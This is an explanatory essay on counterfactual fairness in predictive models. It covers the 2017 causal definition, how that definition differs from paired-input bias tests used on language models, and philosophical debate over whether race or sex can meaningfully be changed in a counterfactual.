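# Does counterfactual fairness make a model fair? The arguments, the proofs and the tests

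## What counterfactual fairness requires of a model

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for the predictions that statistical and machine-learning models make about people. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), with insurance, lending, hiring and predictive policing in mind. Models in these areas learn from records of past decisions and can pick up any discrimination in those decisions.

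A model can treat groups differently even when race and sex are deleted from the records, because other information can stand in for them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017, points out that an address often predicts race with fairly high accuracy. A person's choice of words may also reveal gender or upbringing. The 2017 proposal was to write down how race or sex affects everything else on record about a person, and then to require that the prediction stay the same when race or sex changes and all of those effects change too. Whether meeting this requirement makes a model fair is still disputed, and much of the dispute concerns details that this one-sentence summary leaves out.

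### Causal models and counterfactuals

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that should not be grounds for discrimination. X stands for the other recorded facts about a person, and Y for the outcome to be predicted, such as whether a borrower defaults. A predictor is a rule or trained model that uses a person's data to predict Y. Its prediction is usually written Ŷ ("Y-hat").

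Kusner and colleagues explain counterfactual fairness with the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents, Y, and also makes drivers prefer red cars, X. The insurer can observe the car's color but not the driver's aggression. Members of one racial group, A = 1, are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

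A causal graph is a drawing of such a story, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

A → X ← U → Y

The descendants of A are the variables it causes, directly or through other variables. Here there is only one, X. A structural equation adds the quantities that the graph leaves out, by stating how a variable's value follows from its causes. If X is a score for the taste for red cars, the simplest equations that fit the story are

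X = A + U and Y = U.

A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. U is a background variable, also called an error term, which stands for an unobserved factor, such as temperament, ability or luck, with no observed cause in the model. The model consists of the background variables with their probabilities, the observed variables, and one function for each observed variable. The arrows may not form a loop. Given values for the background variables, the equations determine everything else about the person, which makes it possible to calculate what would have happened under different circumstances.

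The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 2. The first step, abduction, infers the background variable U from the driver's data. Since X = A + U, U = 1. The second step, action, sets A to 0, overriding whatever determined it. The third step, prediction, recomputes everything A affects, with U still at 1. X becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and Y stays at 1. If this driver had belonged to the other group, their taste for red cars would have been weaker and their accident risk the same.

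Real data rarely determine U exactly. The first step usually gives a range of possible values for U, with a probability for each, so the last step gives a probability distribution for every recomputed variable.

### The definition

In the notation of Loftus and colleagues, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every set of recorded facts x, and every pair of values a and a′ of the protected attribute. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction that a person with background U would receive after an intervention set A to a′ and everything downstream of A changed accordingly. What stands to the right of the bar is the person's actual data, and it is the same on both sides, because both sides concern the same person. Put in words, given all that the records show about someone, the prediction must have the same distribution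 whether A keeps its real value or takes another one, with everything A causes changing along with it.

Counterfactual fairness is a condition on individuals, and it is much stronger than a condition on averages. In an extreme case from Loftus and colleagues, race (A) is coded as 0 or 1. The output equals A for the half of the population whose background variable is 1, and 1 − A for the other half. Setting everyone's race to either value leaves the average output at one half, but changing any person's race reverses their output.

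Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a model that gives everybody the same number satisfies it. A perfectly accurate model may violate it. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and people without work default on loans, then group membership is a cause of default, and a lender who acted on perfect knowledge of who will default would violate the condition. Kusner and colleagues intend this result. They regard such a default as the result of people being punished for something outside their control, and they want the predictor to depend only on the part of Y that A does not cause.

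"Counterfactual Fairness" also gives a simple way to comply, with a lemma proving that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A. Intervening on A does not change the distribution of the non-descendants, which include the background variables, because A appears nowhere in the chain of equations that produces them. The distribution of any function of them is therefore unchanged too.

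The lemma does not hold in reverse. A predictor may use a descendant of A if the influence of A cancels out, as it can in the insurer's data, because X − A = U. The lemma also lets a predictor freely use the race of a person's mother, which is a cause of the person's own race and so not a descendant of it. This looks odd at first. Kusner and colleagues answer that the fault would lie in the list of protected attributes, and that anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race.

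Few recorded facts about a person are clearly non-descendants of race or sex, so a modeller who relies only on recorded facts may have nothing left to predict with. Kusner and colleagues propose two alternatives, both of which require stronger assumptions. One is to postulate a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, and estimate it from test scores while accounting for the effects of race and sex on those scores. The other is to assume that each score is the sum of a part due to race and sex and a leftover part, then subtract the first part and predict from the second. They tried both methods on law-school records. Both use ordinary machine learning to fit Y to the estimated background variables instead of the raw data.

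### Standards that need no causal model

Several older standards make do with the data alone. Four of them recur in the debate:

- Fairness through unawareness leaves the protected attribute out of the model's inputs: Ŷ = f(X).
- Demographic parity holds when each group receives each prediction at the same rate: P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a′).
- Equalized odds holds when, among people with the same true outcome, each group receives each prediction at the same rate: P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, A = a′).
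- Calibration holds when, among people given the same prediction, the outcome occurs at the same rate in each group: P(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a′).

A score can come close to calibration and still fail equalized odds. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of a university course text, works through the best-known example, the COMPAS score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used in setting bail. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 42.3% of Black defendants had been marked as medium or high risk, compared with 22.0% of white defendants, so the score clearly fails equalized odds. Among defendants marked as medium or high risk, 65.0% of Black defendants and 59.5% of white defendants were arrested again, which is fairly close to calibration. The news organisation ProPublica called the score biased because of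 the unequal false alarm rates, while Northpointe, which made the score, defended it by citing the similar re-arrest rates. Loftus and colleagues note that a predictor cannot meet both standards when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, except in special cases, such as when the predictor never errs.

Their own objection, more basic than this conflict, is that equalized odds and calibration both judge a model against the recorded outcome Y. If the police are quicker to find that members of a minority have broken parole, Y already contains that bias, and a model can satisfy either standard while reproducing it. Under counterfactual fairness, Y itself is suspect whenever A is among its causes.

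Unawareness has a different weakness, which is that it leaves proxies in place. A proxy is an input that carries information about the protected attribute, as a postcode does in a segregated city. The Stanford text simulates 5,000 loan applicants whose "postcode" depends on their ability to repay, their group and some random noise, and trains a model on the postcode alone. After a flip of each applicant's group and a recalculation of the postcode with the same ability and the same noise, the predicted probability moved by 0.149 on average. The model had never received the group label and was nonetheless far from counterfactually fair. (The chapter also reports that the gap between the groups' average predictions was wider without the label than with it, 0.147 against 0.105. That comparison is less telling, since the model without the label had also lost direct access to ability.)

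### The paired-input test

A much simpler procedure often goes by the same name. The paired-input test changes only the stated attribute, or a sign of it such as a name, holds the rest of the input fixed, and compares the outputs. For a model with inputs x and a, it requires

Ŷ(x, a) = Ŷ(x, a′).

Google's *Fairness*, part of the company's machine-learning course, teaches a version of "counterfactual fairness" that uses no causal model and recomputes nothing. It defines the term for examples "identical in all respects, except a given sensitive attribute". In its example, a college has 100 applicants and knows the group membership of only six. The course compares one majority and one minority applicant with identical qualifications. The model rejects both, so the course concludes that the pair satisfies counterfactual fairness.

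The insurance case shows how much the two procedures can differ. The driver from before has A = 1, U = 1 and therefore X = 2. One insurer predicts risk using the red-car score X, and another uses X − A, the score minus the part that group membership contributes.

| Predictor | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 2) | Paired input (A = 0, X = 2) | Counterfactual (A = 0, X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 1 |
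| X − A | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The predictor X passes the paired-input test, because the test changes A while holding X fixed. It fails counterfactual fairness, because the same driver would have had a score of 1 instead of 2 in the other group. The predictor X − A satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails the paired-input test. Changing the driver's group lowers X and A by the same amount, so the prediction stays at 1. Changing only the group label leaves X at 2, so the prediction rises from 1 to 2.

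The paired-input test seems to give the wrong result in this example. An auditor who ran only that test would pass an insurer that prices on X and flag one that prices on X − A. Yet the insurer that prices on X overcharges one group. It charges this driver, whose true risk is U = 1, for a risk of 2, while an equally aggressive driver from the other group pays for a risk of 1. Pricing on X − A charges both drivers correctly. Since aggression has the same distribution in both groups, X − A also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

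Ordinary regression can produce either predictor. Kusner and colleagues show that a linear regression of accidents on X alone gives a multiple of X, which is counterfactually unfair, whereas a regression on both X and A gives exactly X − A. Here the insurer has to use race to remove its influence from the prediction, and unawareness makes the prediction unfair. However, including a protected attribute does not always make a model counterfactually fair. In another example, a university predicts graduates' later success, and discrimination by sex affects both their grades and that success. A regression on grades and sex learns the discrimination along with the talent, so its predictions are not counterfactually fair.

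Google's version also differs from the 2017 definition in that it compares two people. Suppose a driver from the other group also has a red-car score of 2. With A = 0, that driver must have U = 2, and so is more aggressive than the first. Their records match in everything except race, yet X − A predicts 1 for the first driver and 2 for the second, although neither prediction would change if that driver's own race had been different. The same could be true of Google's two applicants. If discrimination has held down one group's grades, an applicant from that group is likely to be more talented than an applicant from the other group with the same grades.

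The two procedures agree when A causes none of the model's other inputs, because there is then nothing to recompute. That condition rarely holds for race or sex. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) considers whether a man's predicted 60% chance of getting a loan would be the same had he been a woman. It notes that ignoring the connections between his sex and his other features makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, an older requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, describes changing race alone as naive, because the new race and the old zip code may rarely occur together in the population. It instead matches real applicants across groups on their finances, but explicitly does not claim that the matches are valid causal counterfactuals.

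Research on language models mostly uses the paired-input meaning. Because the input is text, the obvious test is to write a passage twice, changing only a name, pronoun or nationality. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines counterfactual fairness as an unchanged output for every pair of inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies the age, gender and nationality in requests for advice, keeps the task description constant, and credits the design to Kusner and colleagues. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative models, also cites them for the idea of altering protected attributes "while all else is held constant". The definition by Kusner and colleagues, however, holds constant only what A does not cause. Some recent papers keep the two meanings separate. *Counterfactual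 Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) recalculates X after changing A. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) starts from the 2017 formula but uses a separate name, counterfactual invariance, for its own requirement, which keeps the rest of the prompt fixed.

The paired-input test is useful because it shows whether a system reacts to the attribute itself. It needs no theory of how race or sex affects people's lives, and anyone with access to the system can run it. Kusner and colleagues accept experiments that randomise the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it. But a CV with only the name changed keeps the same schools, jobs and gaps in employment, so it is not the CV the applicant would have had as a member of another group. A model that passes the paired-input test may therefore fail the test for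 counterfactual fairness, and the reverse is also possible.

### From the standard to fairness

If a predictor satisfies the 2017 equation in some causal model, does it follow that the predictor is fair to the people it concerns? The inference looks safe in the insurer example, but only because the example fixes several things that are unsettled in real cases.

Counterfactual fairness assumes a definite answer to how a particular driver would have turned out if they were of another race, with the same temperament but a different taste in cars. If race is too much a part of a person's life for that question to have a definite answer, the counterfactual is ill-defined and the equation has no clear meaning. Even a well-defined counterfactual may be impossible to know. The example supplies the formula X = A + U, but a real insurer would have to guess it, and Kusner and colleagues concede that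 such equations generally cannot be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable.

Counterfactual fairness blocks every effect of A on the decision, including effects that pass through what some would call a person's own choices. "Counterfactual Fairness", the paper that proposed the standard, therefore also sketches a path-specific version that allows some of these effects. The standard lets a model use anything that A does not cause, such as bad luck, whether or not that is a decent basis for a decision. In the insurer example, the two groups have the same accident rates, so treating each driver consistently also produces equal results for the groups. When consistent treatment does not produce equal results, someone who thinks that group outcomes matter in their own right will want more from a model than counterfactual fairness.

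## Philosophical arguments about what it means to change a person's race or sex

In the insurance example, changing a driver's race meant replacing a 1 with a 0 and working out the consequences. The question of whether that replacement corresponds to anything in the world is older than counterfactual fairness. The statistician Paul Holland addressed it in 1986 with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". For Holland, a cause has to be something that an experimenter could in principle give to a subject or withhold. A drug qualifies, but race and sex do not, because they are attributes, and a subject with a different attribute would no longer be the same subject. Holland concluded that a statement about the "effect" of an attribute only describes how the attribute and an outcome vary together across a population. If so, the arrows that lead out of A in a causal graph represent correlations,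 and there is no causal effect for the three-step calculation to compute.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that the real difficulty is whether an attribute can vary independently of a person's other properties, rather than whether researchers could change it in practice. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, for example, yet it is clear enough what that experiment would look like. But if nobody could belong to another group without differing in every respect, it would make no sense to ask whether group membership caused an outcome or was merely a sign of it.

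Race is usually a less extreme case, but too many different experiments could count as changing it. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines one that alters the genes of a fetus. Weinberger notes that even if this made sense, it would be the wrong experiment for a job candidate rejected last week, because after a whole life as a person of another race, the candidate would probably never have applied.

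### The ambiguity of the counterfactual

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical Black defendant, Bob. A judge or an algorithm has rated him as likely to reoffend, based on where he has lived, his jobs, and his arrests and convictions. If Bob were white, his parents might be white too, or his parents and grandparents, and the change could go back further. His white parents might have raised him in the same majority-Black neighborhood or somewhere else, and his schooling might or might not have been the same.

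Whether a prediction is counterfactually fair can depend on which counterfactual world the modeller chooses. Suppose a risk score adds one point for each earlier arrest and two points for an address in a heavily policed neighborhood. Bob has one arrest and such an address, so he scores 3. If a white Bob would have grown up on the same street and had the same arrest, he would also score 3, and the prediction is counterfactually fair to him. If a white Bob's family would instead have settled long ago in a suburb where the police arrest few people, he might score 0, which would make the same prediction unfair. The definition doesn't specify which world to use, so the modeller decides by including A in the equation for neighborhood or leaving it out. Anthis and Veitch find no established answer in the fairness literature and do not attempt one. Their theorems are for people willing to commit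 to some causal structure.

David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's well-known theory of counterfactuals does not remove the ambiguity. It holds that "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which X happens. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that similarity is too vague. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world after a nuclear holocaust is drastically unlike ours. Causal models replace similarity with equations, which Judea Pearl defends by arguing that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people observe the social world from different positions and form different models of it. Bob's case supports this, because two people could agree on every statistic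 about his city and still disagree about where a white Bob would have grown up.

The ambiguity is a less serious problem for counterfactual fairness than Holland's argument would be if it were right. A modeller can specify which change is meant, and can also try several. A predictor whose output stays the same in every world that anyone might reasonably propose passes the test whichever world is the right one. But such a predictor could make little use of Bob's address, schooling or arrest record, because each differs in at least one of those worlds.

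### Effects of race and parts of race

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, grants that researchers can get round the practical obstacles to manipulating race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian put on white make-up to see how New York would treat a white man. Social scientists do something similar in audit studies, which present employers with matched applicants who differ in some sign of race. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out résumés with randomly assigned names, and the stereotypically white names drew 50% more callbacks than the Black ones. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such studies can be evidence of discrimination, but argues that they do not isolate an effect of race, because a researcher could not add race to an otherwise unchanged person.

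With the philosopher Lily Hu, Kohler-Hausmann turned this objection on fair machine learning in a 2020 paper, *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reconstruct the argument in order to answer it. In outline it runs:

1. Race and sex are social categories. Norms, institutions and unequal relations make them what they are.
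2. Many features that a causal graph shows as effects of race or sex are therefore parts of the category.
3. Two variables can stand in one causal model only if an intervention on one is not already an intervention on the other. This condition is called modularity.
4. A category and its parts fail this condition, so an arrow from race to one of its parts misdescribes the relation between them.

The first premise is widely accepted among academics in some form. Kohler-Hausmann traces the categories "white" and "Black" to forced labor, colonization, immigration law and segregation, which made certain physical features into markers of status. But the argument needs a strong version of the premise. On a thin view, society gives race its importance, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, so education and neighborhood are separate things that race can affect. On a thick view,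 a person's social position is part of their race. The thick view seems to imply that people could change race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can be part of what makes up race without being enough, by itself, to change it. This answers the objection but does not show that the thick view is correct, so a reader who holds the thin view can still reject the argument's second step.

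The second premise depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A wine glass breaks when a spoon strikes it because it is fragile. Its fragility consists in its molecular structure, which does not exist first and then cause the fragility. Kohler-Hausmann applies the same idea to an imaginary society of Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who must step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. An anthropologist who measured the effect of capes on walking would miss that being a Royal is a status and that the sidewalk rule is part of that status.

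Color is an example of why modularity matters. Nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade, so it would be a mistake to draw a causal graph with an arrow from "red" to "crimson". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it is the same kind of mistake to draw an arrow from race to a racially coded name, or from sex to the norms of dress.

This argument affects counterfactual fairness differently from audit studies. An audit study holds education and work history fixed, so if these are parts of race, it changes only part of race. The 2017 definition lets them change. Bob's neighborhood changes with his race whether it is an effect of race or a part of it, so a predictor that uses it is suspect. The definition is more vulnerable in how it treats the background variables, which have to mean the same thing in both worlds. In the insurance example, the background variable U was aggression.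 *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites psychological work in which a push is more likely to count as violent when the person pushing is Black. A defender can answer that other people's judgments of aggression are descendants of race and that U is the real disposition behind them. That seems right for something like reaction time, but it is harder to believe of "professionalism" or "leadership", which may have no content apart from what a particular society expects of particular people.

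### Whether a causal test can do without a moral theory

Kohler-Hausmann's second argument would apply even if every arrow in the graph were correct. It uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a "thick" ethical concept. A thick concept, such as chivalry or piety, both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin one, such as bad or right, only evaluates. Nobody can apply a thick concept without knowing a good deal about the society it comes from. (This use of "thick" is unrelated to the thick view of race.) Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick concept. To call a decision discriminatory is to say that it acts on or reproduces a social category in a morally objectionable way. Finding that an outcome depends on race cannot establish this without an account of what the category is and a theory of what people in it are owed.

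Suppose an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason was her need for physical accommodations at work, not her pregnancy. Deciding whether this is pregnancy discrimination requires knowing what pregnancy involves and having a view about what is fair in light of that. No further experiment on the employer would settle it. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) adds that an audit study might well find that employers treat Katies and Claires differently, but nobody runs that study. If discrimination were just an irrational response to an irrelevant trait, that finding would be as interesting as a difference in how employers treat Gregs and Jamals. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what those names stand for in American history.

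Weinberger accepts most of this but denies that it rules out causal tests. Giving a Non-Royal a cape and a stick would show whether people on the sidewalk treat the two groups differently, which someone might seriously doubt. It would not explain why Royals are privileged or establish whether that is wrong. On this view, we use moral theory to decide which categories to protect, and then a causal test to find out whether a decision depended on one of them.

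In *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, an early workshop draft, Hu (2026) denies that researchers can neatly separate measuring the effect of race from making moral judgments. Hu argues that researchers who define this effect as whatever remains when everything else is held fixed have no place to stop, because there is always some further step between race and a decision, such as the employer's hostility, that they could also hold fixed. If they instead begin with an account of how race affects the decision, that account already includes moral judgments. Hu imagines a company that hires through its employees' referrals in a society where friendships are racially segregated. Access to such a network could be one of the ways race affects hiring, or a separate cause that is correlated with race. Hu argues that data alone cannot settle which it is, and that the answer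 draws on views about which sources of inequality matter and who is responsible for them.

The first half of the dilemma does not apply to the 2017 standard, which blocks every effect of A and so does not need to separate direct effects from other effects. The second half does apply, because a compliant predictor has to remove the influence of referral networks if they are descendants of race, whereas Kusner and colleagues' lemma lets it use them freely if they only correlate with race. However, Hu moves rather quickly from claiming that data do not settle the matter to claiming that values have to. How friendships came to be segregated is also a historical question, and historians can have good evidence about it. Values seem harder to avoid where the histories of race and class are so entangled that "because of race" and "because of class" are both fair descriptions.

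### The consequence for machine learning

Kasirzadeh and Smart apply these arguments directly to counterfactual fairness. They distinguish three views of race. Biological essentialists think that inherited features divide people into races. Skeptics think that there are no races, so they have no variable A to change. Constructivists think that history and power created races, and many of them keep the concept because it is needed to fight injustice. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, a constructivist cannot change A apart from the purposes the category serves. That perhaps leaves only the biological view, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject because it is scientifically outdated and could strengthen harmful associations.

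This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The fact that people keep a concept for political purposes does not show that nobody can reason about its effects. Weinberger's test with the cape and stick also makes no biological assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the 2017 definition as keeping everything about a person the same except race, but only the paired-input test does that. They do later raise the question that fits the definition, asking how anyone knows what does *not* depend on the category.

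Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical proposal, which does not rely on the stronger conclusion, is a list of ten kinds of assumption, each with a question to answer before using a counterfactual in fairness work. Their running example is the claim that Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina. They ask the system's designers to state what they take "Latina" to mean, whom they consulted about it, and why they prefer that account to others. Designers should also say which facts about Nora they hold fixed and whether there is a social justification for doing so, what is lost when race is treated as a random variable, and whether their choices could do harm. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not say which answers would be good enough, so designers can use the list to make a model's assumptions public but not to certify the model.

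### Narrower interventions and perceived race

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. Like Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour, who defended race and sex as causes in 2014, they treat talk of changing race as shorthand for several narrower interventions, such as changing the name on an application. This is a good answer to Holland because an experimenter could carry out each one. It also changes what the standard requires. If A stands for several things, a predictor may be fair with respect to one and unfair with respect to another, and a single node labelled "race" doesn't show the difference.

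In 2011, the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a narrower intervention, which changes the decision-maker's perception of a person's race from the moment the decision-maker first perceives it. Weinberger agrees that this captures something about audit studies, where the question is what the employer would have done had they *thought* the applicant was white. But an employer's perception today cannot explain why the applicant has her qualifications. So a graph with arrows from "race" to both qualifications and hiring stops making sense if "this employer's perception of race" replaces "race".

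If only the perception of an applicant's race changes, nothing already on the applicant's record changes with it, and counterfactual fairness is reduced to the paired-input test. The perceived-race reply supports swapping names in résumés or in language model prompts, but it gives up the distinguishing feature of the 2017 definition, which also changes the parts of the record that race affected.

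Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that even perceived race can be isolated. They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it more accurate to say that the viewers see a witch casting a spell or a woman talking to herself than that they see the same act by a witch or by an ordinary woman. The hat changes what viewers take the act to be, so Ursula cannot vary the hat while holding the act constant.

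Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a prosecutor comparing the files of a Black arrestee and a white arrestee, neither of whom has been arrested before. A prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher lifetime risk of arrest will find the clean record more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. If both were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the white arrestee's file will be the more surprising one. Making the files identical in one respect therefore makes them differ in how surprising the prosecutor finds them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite some evidence for this claim from several studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records.

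They then question how researchers interpret such comparisons. Johann Gaebler and colleagues found in 2022 that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the finding shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors *ought* to treat equal numbers of arrests alike. Someone who thinks prosecutors may take discriminatory policing into account would expect them to charge Black arrestees at a lower rate than white arrestees with the same number of arrests, and would not call the difference discrimination against white arrestees. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the standard of equal treatment that a test of discrimination assumes, but do not conclude that such tests are impossible.

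Part of this worry goes away when a scoring formula makes the decision. The formula uses only its inputs, not an impression of the whole person, so an auditor can change one input and know exactly what changed. Someone must still decide which records deserve the same score, because an arrest count means something different where the police make more arrests.

### Components and signals of race

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". Nobody can manipulate the whole bundle, but researchers can change some of its components, such as a name or a neighborhood, one at a time. Weinberger objects that this does not explain why researchers make the particular changes they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, picked names using birth records and a survey, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably identify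 them as Black names. The names mattered as information about race rather than as components of it.

Weinberger's own proposal starts from this point. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the outcome:

C → S → Y

An ordinary intervention on S would cut its tie to C, and an employer could infer nothing about race from a name with no tie to it. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter leaves C unchanged and gives S the value it would have had if the person were in the other category. If Y changes, C affects Y through S. For example, buyers pay more for an authentic painting than for a near-perfect forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the difference, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The value of authenticity is socially created, but authenticity is more than the certificate that signals it. Weinberger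 thinks the same is true of race, and that a constructivist can therefore accept the test.

The method works best when a decision-maker has one narrow source of information about the category, and it fails when almost everything is a signal of it. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words with her gestures, and a woman played Donald Trump. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't show that gender had not counted against Clinton, because people interpret the same smile differently on a man and a woman. A better experiment would adjust the smiling, then the tone of voice, and so on, with no clear place to stop. Weinberger concedes that in such cases a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning.

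Mossé and colleagues think the proposal gives up more than Weinberger admits. To keep race separate from its signals, one has to count education, neighborhood and social standing as signals too, which leaves little of race itself except appearance and ancestry. This is a return to the thin view, to which the modularity problem never applied.

### Race at two levels of description

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view but drop the assumption that race and its parts have to appear in the same causal model. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in a simpler one, because it is red. An alignment, written τ, translates the detailed model into the simpler one by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating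 always gives the same result as translating first and then changing the color. If it is consistent, "red" is a legitimate cause, even though nobody can change an object's color without changing its shade.

Race, on this proposal, is to a person's appearance, name, schooling and social relations as red is to its shades. Race and its parts sit in separate models, so no model contains an arrow between them and the modularity condition holds within each. An audit study assumes that

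P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)),

where "do" marks an intervention and the two résumés differ only in the name. The equation holds if the alignments are causally consistent.

This answers the claim that a causal model cannot represent a constructed category, but it does not show that the equation is true of actual hiring. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, also changes the race that a résumé suggests, and it may well affect callbacks differently from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". If so, "the effect of race" is an average over different kinds of change, and someone has to choose the weights. Mossé and colleagues regard consistency as largely an empirical question and do not claim to have shown that it holds. They add that the people compared must be morally relevant to each other. An audit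 that sends a man and a woman to interviews in the same skirt compares a man who breaks the norms of dress with a woman who follows them. This is a poor test of how employers treat typical men and women, but a reasonable one for someone who thinks that men in skirts deserve equal treatment.

The framework also separates two counterfactuals that people in the debate tend to conflate. A child named Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. Similarly, we can ask whether a person would have fared better as a member of another racial group, or if race itself had been organized differently. The 2017 definition covers only the first kind of question. Mossé and colleagues suggest that Kohler-Hausmann's appeal to what makes up a category is best understood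 as raising the second kind, which is also causal.

Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, argues that the objection proves too much. Mossé and colleagues note that researchers can estimate what smoking does to health, even though someone who had never smoked might have been a very different person. Weinberger argues that if changing a person's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could tell a rejection based on race from one based on personal dislike, and it would be unclear what a ban on rejecting people because of their race prohibited. These replies succeed against the claim that a category bound up with the rest of a person's life cannot be a cause. They are weaker against the claim that some arrows in a causal diagram join a category to its own parts, since a smoker's other habits are not part of what smoking is.

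### What each side would leave of counterfactual fairness

If Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right, there is no fact about how Bob would have turned out as a white man for a model to get right or wrong. The model's equations could still be useful. In the insurance example, the case for pricing on X − A can rest on the moral claim that people who pose the same risk should pay the same, which compares two actual drivers and needs no counterfactual. A causal model would then list the differences between groups that a predictor should ignore, and the people who built it would have to defend that list on moral grounds. Satisfying counterfactual fairness would show that a predictor ignores those differences, and whether the predictor is fair would depend on whether the list is right.

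If Weinberger is right, some causal questions about race and sex have definite answers, chiefly narrow ones about how a particular decision-maker responded to a particular signal. That supports paired-input tests of résumé screening. It gives much less support to applying the 2017 standard to a risk score built from a person's whole history, because changing the person's race or sex would affect so many things that Weinberger would doubt the change had a clear meaning. The proposal by Mossé and colleagues could in principle also cover the risk score. It would require the different ways of making Bob white to have about the same effect on his score, but in the example above one left it at 3 and another reduced it to 0.

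## Who decides which causal paths are acceptable

Even if everyone agreed on how Bob's life would have gone if he had been white, someone would still have to decide which differences between the two lives a prediction should ignore. The 2017 definition requires it to ignore all of them. This is a strong moral position, because it covers the effects of race and sex on people's qualifications as well as the effects of prejudice. If women are less likely than men to train as surgeons, surgical training is a descendant of sex. A hospital that rates applicants by their training then violates the definition, though few people would want it to stop asking about training.

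Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts that "value judgements are necessary" and treats them as judgments people must make before a machine-learning system can do anything. Some of them come before any question about causal paths.

### Attributes, their causes and the variables in the graph

Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, but their equation applies equally well to any variable. If the protected attribute A were "has repaid earlier loans", a lender could not satisfy the equation while considering repayment history. The reasons for protecting race and not repayment history therefore have to come from outside the mathematics.

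It is less clear what to do about the causes of a protected attribute. A predictor may use anything that A does not cause, including A's own causes, so the 2017 paper suggested protecting the mother's race along with the person's own. In a 2022 paper on the difficulties of causal modelling, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic read this as an explicit requirement to protect every cause of a protected attribute. Silva denies that it was a requirement and takes responsibility for the confusing wording of the passage, which followed a discussion with reviewers. Silva thinks protecting the causes makes sense only in some cases, and that no automated procedure should decide which.

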